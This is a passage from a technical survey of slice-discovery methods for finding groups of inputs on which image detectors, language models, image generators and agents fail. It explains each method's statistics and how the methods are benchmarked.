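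*HiBug2* therefore asks a GPT model for attributes of all three kinds. It shows the GPT model pairs of images from the dataset and asks how they differ, which can reveal the dataset's quirks. It also asks what might make the task hard, such as features that make two similar classes easy to confuse. For each attribute, the GPT model then proposes a list of permitted values, extends the list after looking at some of the images, and assigns a value to every image. The list includes "not visible", so the GPT model doesn't have to guess the colour of something outside the picture.

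*HiBug2* discards slices with fewer than ten images and builds larger combinations of attributes only from those that remain. With four attributes, this was about 510 times as fast as trying every combination. *HiBug2* then removes any slice on which the model does better than on the broader slice containing it, because the extra attribute doesn't help explain the errors.

The search can return thousands of slices. *HiBug2* counts a slice as weak if the model's score on it is at least 0.2 below its overall score, which for accuracy means 20 percentage points. With three attributes per slice, it found 1,086 weak slices for an older image classifier that distinguished five types of bear, and between 2,014 and 4,808 for four object detectors. One of the bear slices is easy to understand, because the classifier confused white teddy bears with polar bears. But thousands of slices are too many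 for a person to inspect, and some are probably due to chance. If a detector misses 5% of pedestrians at random, about 1.2% of slices of ten people will contain at least three misses and pass the 20-point threshold. A search of 100,000 such slices would therefore produce more than 1,000 false alarms.

*HiBug2* compared the worst tenth of the slices for each of four detectors and found an average overlap of 86%. For the three bear classifiers, the overlap was only 31%. This is probably because the detectors fail on the same difficult scenes, while the classifiers' mistakes depend more on their training data. A weak slice from one detector is therefore worth testing on another.

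*HiBug2* also suggests slices that the test data may not contain. It replaces one value in a known weak slice with the most similar alternative, or prompts the GPT model to predict weak combinations. In all three tasks, performance on the suggested slices was 7.6% to 64.6% below average. A tester still needs images of a suggested slice to check it, but knows which images to collect.

The GPT model sometimes assigns the wrong value. *HiBug2* argues that a few wrong labels barely change the average performance on a slice, which is reasonable for a common attribute but not for a rare one. Suppose 300 of 10,000 pedestrians are hidden at night. If a helper model correctly labels 68% of them as "hidden at night" but also gives that label to just 1.4% of the other 9,700, the slice will contain 340 people, 136 of whom don't belong there.

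### Attributes from an operational design domain

Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate how much such mistakes distort the error rates. They also choose the attributes differently, taking them from published work on how to describe a driving system's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work. For pedestrians, these attributes include age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour, occlusion and size. Safety teams usually have to describe this domain, so a weak slice uses the same terms as their documents, and developers know which data to collect.

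The pipeline first crops the image to each pedestrian, using the box in the dataset's labels, so that the helper model, CLIP, processes only that person. For each attribute, CLIP compares the crop with a text for each possible value and picks the closest. A few attributes come directly from the dataset. The results go into a table with one row per pedestrian and a column that records whether the model under test made an error. SliceLine then searches the table for slices defined by one or two attributes. In most of the experiments, a slice's error rate had to be at least 1.5 times the average.

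Gannamaneni and colleagues removed the smallest pedestrians before the search. Neither CLIP nor a person can reliably judge the age or gender of a figure a few pixels high, and size affects detection so strongly that it would have dominated the list. The results therefore provide little information about people far from the car.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Let $p$ be the share of "hidden at night" labels that are right, and $q$ the share of "not hidden at night" labels that are right. The true error rate is $e_1$ for people who are hidden at night and $e_0$ for everyone else. The tester sees only the error rates of the labelled groups, which mix the two:

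$$a=p\,e_1+(1-p)\,e_0,\qquad b=(1-q)\,e_1+q\,e_0 .$$

Here $a$ is the observed rate for people with the label and $b$ is the rate for people without it. Suppose $p$ is 60% and $q$ is 99%, as they would be with the helper model above, and the true error rates are 30% and 4%. Then

$$a=0.6\times0.30+0.4\times0.04=0.196,\qquad b=0.01\times0.30+0.99\times0.04=0.0426 .$$

The observed rates are 19.6% and 4.26%, so the labels hide about a third of the slice's error rate. Solving the two equations for $e_1$ gives the correction:

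$$e_1=\frac{q\,a-(1-p)\,b}{p+q-1}=\frac{0.99\times0.196-0.4\times0.0426}{0.59}=\frac{0.177}{0.59}=0.30 .$$

This recovers the true rate of 30%. The formula requires $p$ and $q$, which Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate by checking 60 images by hand for each attribute value. With 60 images, an estimate of 60% has a standard error of about six percentage points. If the tester estimated $p$ as 54% or 66%, the formula would return 33% or 28%, which is still good enough to identify the slice.

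Subtracting one equation from the other shows when the correction becomes unreliable:

$$e_1-e_0=\frac{a-b}{p+q-1} .$$

The correction multiplies the observed gap between the groups by $1/(p+q-1)$, which is 1.7 in the example. If $p+q$ is close to 1, the labels give almost no information about which inputs belong to the slice and the factor becomes very large, so the pipeline discards such slices.

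The formula also assumes that, within each true group, the detector fails equally often whether or not CLIP labelled the person correctly. This is doubtful because a person in deep shadow is hard for both networks to recognize. Suppose the detector misses 20% of the hidden people whom CLIP labels correctly and 51% of those whom CLIP mislabels. The true rate for the group is 30%, but the formula returns about 20%. The formula can also overestimate the rate. If the 136 people whom CLIP wrongly puts in the slice are in poor light, and the detector misses 15% of them, the formula returns about 37%.

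Gannamaneni and colleagues derive the extra terms that would correct for this dependence. The pipeline leaves them out because a tester would have to compare the detector's errors on correct and incorrect labels by hand for every attribute. For pairs of attributes, the pipeline combines the accuracies of the single attributes instead of checking each pair. This ignores that a dark image can make CLIP wrong about both attributes.

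### Tests on synthetic data and portraits

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tested the correction on an artificial table with 200,000 rows and nine yes-or-no attributes. They planted errors on certain attributes, then generated wrong labels at three levels of quality and repeated each experiment 100 times. Of the 162 possible slices with one or two attributes, about 30 were weak.

With good labels, the correction made almost no difference. With medium or bad labels, the groups' observed error rates moved closer together and many weak slices disappeared from the results. The corrected rates were close to the true ones or too high. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran the search on both the observed and the corrected rates and merged the two lists, which recovered most of the weak slices but also produced some false alarms. They had designed the data to exclude correlations, so this test doesn't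 measure how well the method works when the detector and the helper model fail on the same inputs.

A second test used 202,599 celebrity portraits that already had human labels for 40 attributes. The model under test correctly recognised that the portrait showed a person 94.4% of the time. The seven highest-ranked slices all involved hats, apparently because the model often classified the hat instead of the person and answered "artifact". The table shows three of the seven.

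| Slice | Observed error rate | Corrected | True (human labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

Across all seven slices, the correction reduced the average distance from the true rate from about 16 percentage points to 10. The corrected rate was too high in six of the seven. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating is safer than underestimating, which makes sense when choosing slices to inspect. An overestimate is less acceptable if the number will be reported as the model's error rate.

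The merged list included the six worst slices according to the human labels. Without the correction, the top slice was people with hats and pale skin. The merged list left it out because CLIP is poor at judging pale skin and the accuracy check marked the slice as invalid. Most of the seven slices amount to the same finding, since "not bald" adds little to "wearing a hat". The slice of women in hats is more informative because its true error rate is far above the others.

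### Weaknesses in public pedestrian models

The group of BDD100k pedestrians with an estimated error rate of 22%, mentioned in the first section, consists of people who are occluded and whose images are not blurry. The five highest-ranked slices for this detector were:

| Slice | Pedestrians | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not blurry, occluded | 319 | 22.1% |
| Not blurry, dark clothing | 508 | 21.0% |
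| Not blurry, adult | 466 | 14.7% |
| Not blurry | 773 | 12.6% |
| Not blurry, male | 582 | 12.6% |

The detector's apparent weakness on sharp images is surprising, and errors in the labels make it doubtful. In the manual check, only 48% of the "not blurry" labels and 71% of the "blurry" labels were right. Correcting for these errors multiplies the observed gap by about 5. If both accuracies were six points lower, the factor would be about 14, and if both were six points higher, it would be about 3. The estimates are also inconsistent. They imply about 107 misses among the 508 people in dark clothing, more than the 98 in the whole "not blurry" group. The occlusion labels come from the dataset, so occlusion is a more credible weakness than sharpness.

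On Cityscapes, another driving dataset, the model tested was a segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to a class. Its five weakest slices all involved dark skin. The estimated error rate was 10.5% for adults with dark skin, compared with 1.5% for pedestrians overall. Here the correction factor was only about 2, because 55% of the "dark" labels and 95% of the "white" labels were right. But many of these scenes are rather grey, and CLIP may have labelled people in shadow as dark-skinned, so some of the gap might come from the lighting. A developer should have people relabel these pedestrians before deciding, because a gap this large would be serious if it is real.

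The third model, for railways, failed on 64% of pedestrians and did worst on young people. For young people with dark skin, the estimated error rate was 100%. The reported drop in performance implies that the formula returned about 110%, which is impossible. The labels for both attributes were poor (42% correct for "young" and 56% for "dark"), so the 100% estimate is better treated as a reason to examine the slice than as a measurement.

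### GH-ESD: testing statements about relations

Some failures can't be described by a list of attributes, even if every label is correct. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bicycle partly hidden by a person. The attributes "bicycle" and "occluded" don't specify what is in front of the bicycle. Another example is a dumpster that a detector mistakes for a truck because it looks like one. The method, released in December 2025, replaces attributes with statements that a helper model can judge true or false.

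A language model writes some of the statements from a short description of the task, listing likely difficulties such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A second model captions particular regions of the test images, and the language model turns recurring details into further statements, which can capture patterns specific to the dataset.

The method then checks each statement against single objects instead of whole images. The objects include those the model under test got right, those it missed and its false alarms. In a street scene with ten pedestrians, nine correct detections could otherwise mask one miss. For each object, a vision-language model receives the image, the object's location and the statement, and has to answer yes or no. The matching score compares the model's internal scores $z$ for the two answers:

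$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}} .$$

If $z_{\text{yes}}$ is 2 and $z_{\text{no}}$ is 0, the matching score is 0.88. A small open model can score 1,000 images in about ten seconds on one graphics processor.

Gannamaneni and colleagues correct the error rate of a fixed list of attributes. Zhang and colleagues argue that this correction doesn't suit an open-ended set of statements, so they test whether errors become more common as the matching score rises, as they should if a statement describes a real weakness. The program keeps the objects that score above 0.5, sorts them by score and moves a window along the list. In each window with at least five objects, it fits a straight line to the errors. It accepts the statement if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

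Zhang and colleagues describe this as a test for a consistent rise, but one steep window is enough to pass. If five objects score 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, and the model fails only on the last, the slope is 10. Wide windows would make such accidents less likely. Zhang and colleagues also try a rank correlation, which measures whether errors rise with the score across many objects and includes a test of whether the rise could be due to chance. It did about as well and seems safer.

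In their examples, the method accepted dumpsters that resemble trucks. It rejected very distant cars because the errors didn't rise steadily with the score. The result for cars hidden by trees was inconclusive because there were too few of them. On one benchmark, the method returned 102 slices, compared with 3,666 combinations from *HiBug2*. It also scored higher, although Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves.

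Zhang and colleagues also used the bicycle slice to retrain a detector. Average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6% when training gave more weight to groups with high losses, including those from images that matched the slice. Ordinary retraining on images with bicycles raised it to 28.6%. But the weighted run also used a learning rate five times as high, so the slice may not account for all of the improvement.

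### Failures outside the list

A search over attributes can find only failures that the listed attributes describe. HUDD, for example, grouped together faces with visible teeth. If a table has no column for teeth, those failures are spread across slices for head angle, lighting and so on, and may not raise any slice's error rate noticeably. A search that stops at combinations of two attributes will also miss a weakness that appears only when three occur together.

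An operational design domain doesn't guarantee a complete list of attributes. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the published descriptions for driving omit some properties that matter for safety. They also restricted their search to missed pedestrians, because searching for false alarms would require a list of almost everything else that can appear in a street. Asking a language model makes the list longer, but Zhang and colleagues concede that their statements may not be complete either.

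Attribute search is a compromise between the two approaches in the first section. The tester must name the possible classes in advance, as in equivalence partitioning, and the failures only determine which of them matter. Clustering doesn't require named classes, so it makes sense to use both. A tester can run the attribute search first, set aside the errors that the confirmed slices explain, and cluster the rest together with the correct results. If the detector's remaining misses form a tight group with a recognisable theme, the list needs a new attribute.

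## Finding slices in language and image-generation models

A tester can check a pedestrian detector against labels, but a chatbot's answer or a generated image usually has no single correct version, so a person or another model has to judge whether it is acceptable. If a model is the judge, its mistakes can look like failures of the model under test.

Inputs are also much easier to get. Photographing 300 more people half hidden at night would take weeks, but a program can write 300 prompts in minutes. A tester can look for failures that no existing test set covers, and test a suspected slice with as many new inputs as the budget allows. But one prompt may test several skills. If a model gets a word problem about triangles wrong, it may have failed at geometry or at arithmetic, and the wrong answer alone may not show which.

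### Describing clusters of errors in words

Text classifiers are the simplest case because they still have labels, which determine what counts as a failure. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) clusters labelled texts by embedding and keeps the clusters on which the classifier's error rate is above its overall rate. One language model, the explainer, writes a sentence describing each cluster. A second, the evaluator, checks which texts inside and outside the cluster the sentence fits. The explainer revises the sentence, for up to five rounds, until it fits more than 80% of the texts in the cluster and less than 20% of those outside. The slicing function is the final sentence, applied by the evaluator.

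A sentence can pass these thresholds even if most of the texts it fits are outside the cluster. Suppose a cluster holds 50 of 2,000 texts. A sentence that fits 41 texts in the cluster and 370 outside it would pass, but only a tenth of the texts it fits would come from the cluster. If the model misclassifies 60% of the texts in the cluster and 15% of the rest, its error rate on the texts that fit the sentence would be below 20%.

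Menon and Srivastava used the descriptions to write 1,000 new training texts. On a news dataset, these raised a small classifier's accuracy from 75.8% to 83.4%, while new texts based on sample errors, without a description, raised it to 80.7%. On a task that sorts questions by type, the texts written with descriptions raised accuracy from 58.5% to 79.2%, and those written without them raised it to 78.0%. All these accuracies were measured on the validation set, which also supplied the clusters.

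These experiments used GPT-3.5 as the explainer. With GPT-4 Turbo, refining the sentences improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on the news data and lowered it by 1.5 on the questions, so refinement may be unnecessary with a better explainer. The descriptions did help people in a study with 24 participants. Those who read a description were right 79.2% of the time about whether new texts belonged to a cluster, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only sample texts.

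### Asking a person which errors belong together

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, define a slice by a person's answers instead of a sentence describing it. In their example, GPT-5 wrongly answered "Montreal" when asked whether London or Montreal is further north, and wrongly said that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. An algorithm could show a person the second error and ask whether it is the same kind of mistake as the first. The replies train the slicing function, a small classifier that predicts whether other examples belong to the slice.

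They tested the idea on toxicity classification, using a public collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not. The slices were groups that people had already defined, some based on identity, such as "female" or "Christian", and others on reactions, such as "disagree" or "sad".

The slice classifier received one of two representations of each comment, both taken from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The first was the raw embedding from the second-to-last layer. The second came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an embedding into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

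Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the next comment to ask about. Three strategies pick comments that the slice classifier is uncertain about. For a yes-or-no question, all three choose the comment whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. Three other strategies pick a varied set of comments, and a baseline picks at random. The uncertainty strategies reached higher accuracy with fewer labels. The table shows the best results for the "disagree" slice.

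| Representation | Slice classifier | Membership labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding | Neural network | 250 of 12,504 | 85.8% |
| Raw embedding | Support vector machine | 3,500 | 81.0% |
| Sparse features | Neural network | 1,460 of 12,416 | 82.2% |
| Sparse features | Support vector machine | 1,000 | 83.0% |

The best result needed only 2% of the labels, although the neural network required careful tuning. The support vector machine, a simpler classifier, needed little tuning and did better with the sparse features. Identity slices needed only a few hundred labels, presumably because certain words identify them. The "disagree" and "sad" slices hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

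These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is. If 15% of the comments belonged to it, a classifier that labelled every comment as outside it would be 85% accurate. Zhang and colleagues also picked the highest test accuracy for each setup, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. People had defined the groups in advance, so the experiment measures how easily a classifier can learn to recognise a group, not whether the method finds groups on which the toxicity model fails.

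### Sorting benchmark questions by skill

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into skills before looking at the errors. A language model describes the skill that each question tests, leaving out the question's specific content. The program embeds these descriptions and groups them with k-means, then keeps splitting each cluster the same way until it has a tree with one question at each leaf. Finally, a language model names each branch by summarising the branches below it.

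The slicing function is a path through the tree. To place a new question, the program embeds its skill description and, at each fork, takes the branch with the nearest cluster centre. How failure is judged depends on the benchmark. In mathematics, the program can use the answer key. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry with trigonometry.

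To decide whether a branch is weak, the program uses a binomial test, which asks how likely such a low score would be if the model's true accuracy were equal to a threshold $\tau$. With $n$ questions and $c$ correct answers, this probability is

$$P(X\le c)=\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom nk\tau^k(1-\tau)^{n-k}.$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 50%. A branch with 7 correct answers out of 20 would not count as weak at the usual 5% level, because a model with 50% accuracy would get 7 or fewer right 13% of the time. A branch with 14 correct out of 40 has the same accuracy but would count as weak, because the probability of getting 14 or fewer right is only 4%.

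The program reports a weak branch only if every sufficiently large branch directly below it is weak too. So if a model does badly on abstract algebra but well on basic arithmetic operations, the program keeps searching instead of reporting "algebra". Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests, so some reported branches may only look weak by chance. But when they placed new questions in the tree, the model's performance on the weak branches was generally below the threshold.

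The EvalTree paper compares its method with two older ones. TextDiff prompts a language model to describe what distinguishes a sample of passed questions from a sample of failed ones, while QualEval sorts questions into a flat list of skills. Models scored lower on new questions testing the weaknesses EvalTree identified than on those testing the weaknesses the other methods identified. Finding 20 weaknesses with EvalTree cost about a twentieth as much as with TextDiff and an eighth as much as with QualEval.

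EvalTree puts each question in only one branch at each level, so if a model fails trigonometry questions because of poor arithmetic, the tree may identify trigonometry as the weakness. QualEval can assign a question to several skills, which seems more realistic. EvalTree also builds the same tree for every model, so it can miss a failure that cuts across skills, such as trouble with long questions.

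### Writing new questions and prompts

A tree of skills can only divide up the questions that a benchmark already contains. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, use a language model to write new ones. Their search stores every question it has tried as a node in a tree, and from a node $u$ it moves to the child $v$ with the highest score:

$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}} .$$

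$N(v)$ counts the new questions tried from node $v$ or the nodes below it, and $E(v)$ counts how many of these the model got wrong. The first term favours nodes that have led to failures, and the second favours nodes the search has rarely tried. From the chosen node, the helper model either changes details of the question or writes one on a topic the search has not covered.

The program then clusters the failures, using an embedding of each question together with a written account of the error. Questions about different subjects can therefore share a cluster if the tested model made the same kind of mistake on them. A language model compares failures near each cluster's edge with similar questions that the tested model got right, then describes the cluster. This description is the closest thing the method has to a slicing function.

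To reduce false failures, Huang and colleagues use only questions whose answers can be verified, and the helper model can search the web or run code to check them. In a search that started from a general-knowledge benchmark, GPT-4o mini got 65% of the questions wrong. The search kept returning to areas where the model had already failed, so 65% is not an estimate of its ordinary error rate.

*Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explores image generators more systematically, starting from 758 objects and 437 attributes, such as colours, materials and weather. It tests each object alone, then with one attribute, then with two. For each combination, it writes a prompt, generates 25 images and asks Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that reads images and text, to identify the object and attributes from multiple-choice lists. A combination counts as a failure slice if the success rate is below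 80%. The prompt serves as the slicing function, so it is always clear which images belong to a slice.

If a combination fails, the program skips every longer combination that contains it. For instance, if "dog" fails, it doesn't try "jumping dog". This keeps the slices simple and avoids generating many images, although an extra attribute occasionally makes a prompt easier. A small network also predicts which combinations are likely to fail, which roughly doubled the speed of finding failures.

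The table gives the failure slices among the combinations tested on two older image generators, from 2022 and 2023.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 162 of 758 (21%) | 91 of 758 (12%) |
| One attribute | 113,418 of 134,816 (84%) | 108,111 of 150,170 (72%) |
| Two attributes | 133,850 of 303,893 (44%) | 331,740 of 889,487 (37%) |

SDXL Turbo has more failure slices in total only because it passed more of the simple prompts and so was tested on many more complicated ones. Its failures included drawing a paper aeroplane instead of a paper helicopter. Of two later models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often made a pink tomato red, and Flux.1-dev rarely produced a square camera. Chen and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended to do worse on things that were rare in its training data, but it also failed on fairly common ones, such as badminton.

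### When the judge is wrong

The failure rates, which run as high as 84%, depend partly on how often the judge is mistaken. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen's answers with people's and found that they agreed 96% of the time on objects but only about 85% of the time on attributes. If a generator gets an attribute right in all 25 images, and the judge wrongly rejects each image with a probability of 15%, there is a 16% chance that fewer than 20 images pass. The group would then be labelled a failure slice even though the generator made no mistakes.

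This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent, and the result is worse if they cluster. A judge that can't recognise a style of lighting will reject almost every image with that lighting, and generating more images won't help. The human comparison used only five images per attribute, too few to identify the attributes that the judge handles badly.

More generally, let $f$ be the true failure rate, $a$ the share of acceptable outputs that the judge rejects and $m$ the share of failures that it accepts. The observed failure rate is

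$$f(1-m)+(1-f)\,a .$$

For example, a chatbot might fail on 5% of questions in both English and Welsh. If the judge catches every failure but also rejects 2% of the good English answers and 20% of the good Welsh ones, the observed failure rates are 6.9% and 24%. A slice discovery method would report Welsh as a weakness of the chatbot when it is a weakness of the judge. Mistakes about failure can thus create a gap where none exists, whereas CLIP's mistakes about which people belonged to a slice, in the attribute searches described earlier, usually made real gaps look smaller.

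Human judges can cause the same problem. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below much weaker models on a branch about ethical and sensitive communication. The branch contained many toxic requests, and the low rankings reflected voters' tendency to prefer models that complied over those that refused. Retraining GPT-4 to raise its ranking on this branch would therefore have been a mistake.

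A tester can look for such errors by having people regrade a random sample of outputs from the slice and another from the rest of the data. Both samples should include outputs the judge accepted, since regrading only rejected outputs would miss failures that the judge accepted.

### Failures in agent transcripts

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as editing files or browsing websites, and may make several mistakes. In *AgentRx* (2026), three annotators marked the earliest mistake from which the agent never recovered. They developed failure categories while reading the transcripts, then finalized the definitions before applying them to more transcripts.

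Automatic labels need more checking. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) uses rules to sort failures into seven types and compares the rule-based labels for 150 failed runs with labels from three language models. For five of the types, the rule-based label matched the models' majority label in 77% of the runs that had one. The models never assigned the other two types, because the information that defines them had been removed from the transcripts. The paper cautions that this comparison does not replace human validation and uses the types only to compare overall patterns.

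In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked their failure groups more thoroughly. They collected 1,244 failures from 22 agent setups and had a language model explain what went wrong in each. Their program groups failures with similar explanations and writes a sentence describing each group's shared error. A language model then acts as the slicing function by deciding whether the sentence fits a new failure. Two people examined 30 failures that the program had not used to form the groups. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar descriptions from other groups. But 361 of the 565 groups contained only one failure, so most groups are not yet evidence of a pattern.

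The program can also write new tasks that keep the suspected cause and change the setting. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved its report, the new task might ask it to query a database and save the result. Among the 94 explanations tested on at least three new tasks, the error recurred in at least two thirds of the tasks for 20, in fewer for 26 and in none for 48. Unlike a cluster of failures, these tests also include cases where the agent avoids the error.

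An error can pass this test without being very frequent, because a task counts if the error appears in any of several attempts. With three attempts, an error that has a 30% chance of appearing in each attempt would show up in about two thirds of tasks.

Agent tests also need a program that checks the final result, and that checker can be wrong. While building tasks, Huang and colleagues first confirmed that a reference solution passed and that doing nothing failed. A reviewing model then rejected another 638 of 1,451 drafts. In 255 rounds, it flagged a checker for enforcing a requirement missing from the instructions, so an agent could follow the instructions fully and still fail. Huang and colleagues also inspected 20 of the resulting test environments by hand and found one with a wrong expected answer and five more that were ambiguous about the required format.

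## How often the methods recover known failure groups

Researchers score slice discovery methods on known failure groups, most of which they created themselves. The published scores range from 0 to 1, and a method can do well in one comparison and fail almost completely in another. Much of this variation comes from how researchers score the slices and create the failures.

### Scoring the slices

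Suppose a method searches the invented pedestrian detector's results and returns a slice of 50 people. Forty of them belong to the group of 300 who are partly hidden at night. Of the ten people in the slice that the slicing function ranks highest, nine belong to that group.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision-at-10 | 9 of the ten strongest members belong to the group | 0.9 |
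| Slice purity | 40 of the slice's 50 members belong to the group | 0.8 |
| Coverage | the slice contains 40 of the group's 300 members | 13% |

Precision-at-10 matters most to someone who will look at a few images and guess the theme, while purity matters more if the whole slice will serve as a test class. Low coverage can lead to a description that is too narrow. Plumb and colleagues point to an example in the Domino paper in which the failure group was people wearing glasses, but the method returned only images of men. A user could wrongly conclude that the model is biased by gender.

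When a method returns several slices, researchers often match each known group to the slice with the highest precision-at-10. This gives a method many chances to score by luck, so a score of 0.2 can mean very little. If 25 slices were random samples of the 10,000 pedestrians, there would be a 58% chance that at least one had two or more members of the night group in its top ten, and so scored at least 0.2.

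Plumb and colleagues score the full set of slices instead. A slice $\hat S$ belongs to a known group $G$ if its purity is at least $\lambda_p$. They pool all the slices that belong to $G$ and calculate the coverage of the pool:

$$\text{coverage}(G)=\frac{\big|\,G\cap\bigcup\{\hat S:\text{purity}(\hat S,G)\ge\lambda_p\}\big|}{|G|} .$$

A method discovers $G$ if this coverage is at least $\lambda_r$. The discovery rate is the share of known groups that the method discovers, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned slices that belong to no known group.

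With both thresholds at 0.8, the slice of 50 pedestrians belongs to the night group because 40 of them (80%) are members of that group. But the method hasn't discovered the group, because those 40 are only about 13% of its 300 members. Six such slices with no members in common would contain 240 members, or 80% of the group, which meets the threshold. Pooling slices makes sense because a person who sees one slice of zebras with people and another of zebras without people can combine them.

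Computing the false discovery rate requires a complete list of the model's failure groups. Without one, a slice that looks like a false discovery may be a real failure group that nobody has labelled.

### Domino and 1,235 constructed cases

For their 2022 study of Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a trained model and at least one labelled failure group. They created the failures by changing the training data to match the three causes from the first section. To make a subclass rare, they cut it to between 1% and 10% of its class. To create a spurious correlation, they resampled the data until the label and another attribute had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8. To introduce wrong labels, they corrupted 1% to 30% of the labels in a subclass. They kept a case only if the model's accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower on the group than elsewhere.

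| Cause of failure | Photographs | Chest X-rays | Brain recordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subclass | 177 | 15 | 10 | 202 |
| Spurious correlation | 520 | 176 | 10 | 706 |
| Wrong labels | 287 | 30 | 10 | 327 |

Each method searched one set of labelled data, and the researchers scored its slicing functions on another. Domino recovered 36% of the groups, and no earlier method recovered more than 23%. These rates mostly reflect photographs, which make up 80% of the cases, and spurious correlations, which make up 57%.

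If a method recovers 36% of known failure groups, a search that finds none is weak evidence that the model has none. For a model with three groups, a method with an independent 36% chance of finding each would find all three only 5% of the time and none 26% of the time. Eyuboglu and colleagues, who created Domino, warn that tools like it could give developers a false sense of security.

The 36% may also understate what the method found, because a trained model can have real failure slices besides the labelled ones, and a method gets no credit for returning them. To avoid this problem, the researchers also ran tests with simulated predictions in place of a trained model's. For photographs, the simulated model was right 40% of the time inside the failure group and 75% elsewhere, with the remaining errors scattered at random. Scores were often higher with simulated predictions, partly because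 the researchers could make the performance gap large.

They used the simulated predictions to compare embeddings while keeping Domino's clustering the same:

| Data | Embedding | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | CLIP (trained on images and text) | 0.57 |
| Photographs | BiT (trained on images only) | about 0.48 |
| Photographs | Network with random weights | about 0.34 |
| Chest X-rays | Trained on X-rays and reports | 0.77 |
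| Chest X-rays | BiT | 0.70 |
| Brain recordings | Trained on recordings and reports | 0.70 |
| Brain recordings | Seizure classifier | 0.53 |

The random network had learned nothing about images, yet about a third of the top ten members came from the right group, so a score of 0.34 on these photographs is unimpressive. The difference for brain recordings is large but comes from only 30 cases, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. With trained models, CLIP's lead over BiT on photographs disappeared.

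Rare subclasses were generally harder to find than wrong labels or spurious correlations, whatever the embedding, presumably because the data contained so few examples of them. For X-rays, the trained model's own embedding was the worst choice for rare subclasses and wrong labels, but it was competitive for spurious correlations.

Eyuboglu and colleagues then kept the embedding the same and compared ways of forming slices. On photographs with rare or mislabelled groups, Domino's precision-at-10 was 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best method. On photographs with spurious correlations, however, Domino did worse than a baseline that doesn't cluster and only returns the cells of the confusion matrix, such as all the misses or all the false alarms.

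A list of every miss can score well without any information about what defines the failure group, as long as most misses belong to that group. Suppose a test set contains 800 collapsed lungs with a chest drain and 200 without, and the model misses 5% of the first group and 50% of the second. That gives 40 misses with a drain and 100 without, so 71% of all misses belong to the failure group. A list of every miss would do badly for the pedestrian detector, where only 18% of the misses are people partly hidden at night.

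A list of all the errors is also the trivial solution rejected in the first section. But when a correlation is strong, reading the list may be enough, as it was for the radiologist who noticed the drains, and it takes very little effort to try this before running a more complicated method.

### SpotCheck and planted failures

Plumb and colleagues wanted models whose failure groups were all known, so they built SpotCheck (released in 2022, revised in 2023), a benchmark of computer-drawn images of squares, rectangles, circles and text. The model predicts whether an image contains a square. In each dataset, six to eight features vary, such as the colour of the square or the texture of the background. A failure group is a combination of five to seven feature values, such as a blue striped square with text on a speckled background.

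The researchers planted each group by giving the wrong label to every training image in it. All the test labels were correct. The trained models classified 99% of the other images correctly and almost none of the images in the planted groups, so there could not be another large failure group.

The researchers trained 100 models, each with one to three known failure groups. Every method searched only the test images containing a square and could return up to ten slices. One method, Barlow, fits a decision tree to the features of a separate network trained to resist small changes to its input.

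The researchers then planted failures in models trained on COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. These models detected animals, vehicles or furniture, and a failure group might be images of zebras, or of elephants with people. Wrong labels didn't always produce the intended failure, so the researchers kept only the 65 of 90 models whose detection rate was at least 20 percentage points lower in every planted group than on the other images. A third, smaller test used photographs from the OpenImages collection, with failures on particular kinds of bird.

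| Method | Synthetic images | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| *Required purity and coverage* | *0.8 and 0.8* | *0.5 and 0.5* | *0.5 and 0.3* |

The table shows discovery rates. The thresholds were much laxer for the COCO photographs, and at the original thresholds those rates could only have been lower, so the fall from 0.88 to 0.48 understates how much harder the search became.

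PlaneSpot came first in all three tests, but its lead on photographs is uncertain. On COCO, its rate and Domino's each have a standard error of 0.05, so the difference is about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the results as independent. On OpenImages, the top three methods are too close to rank.

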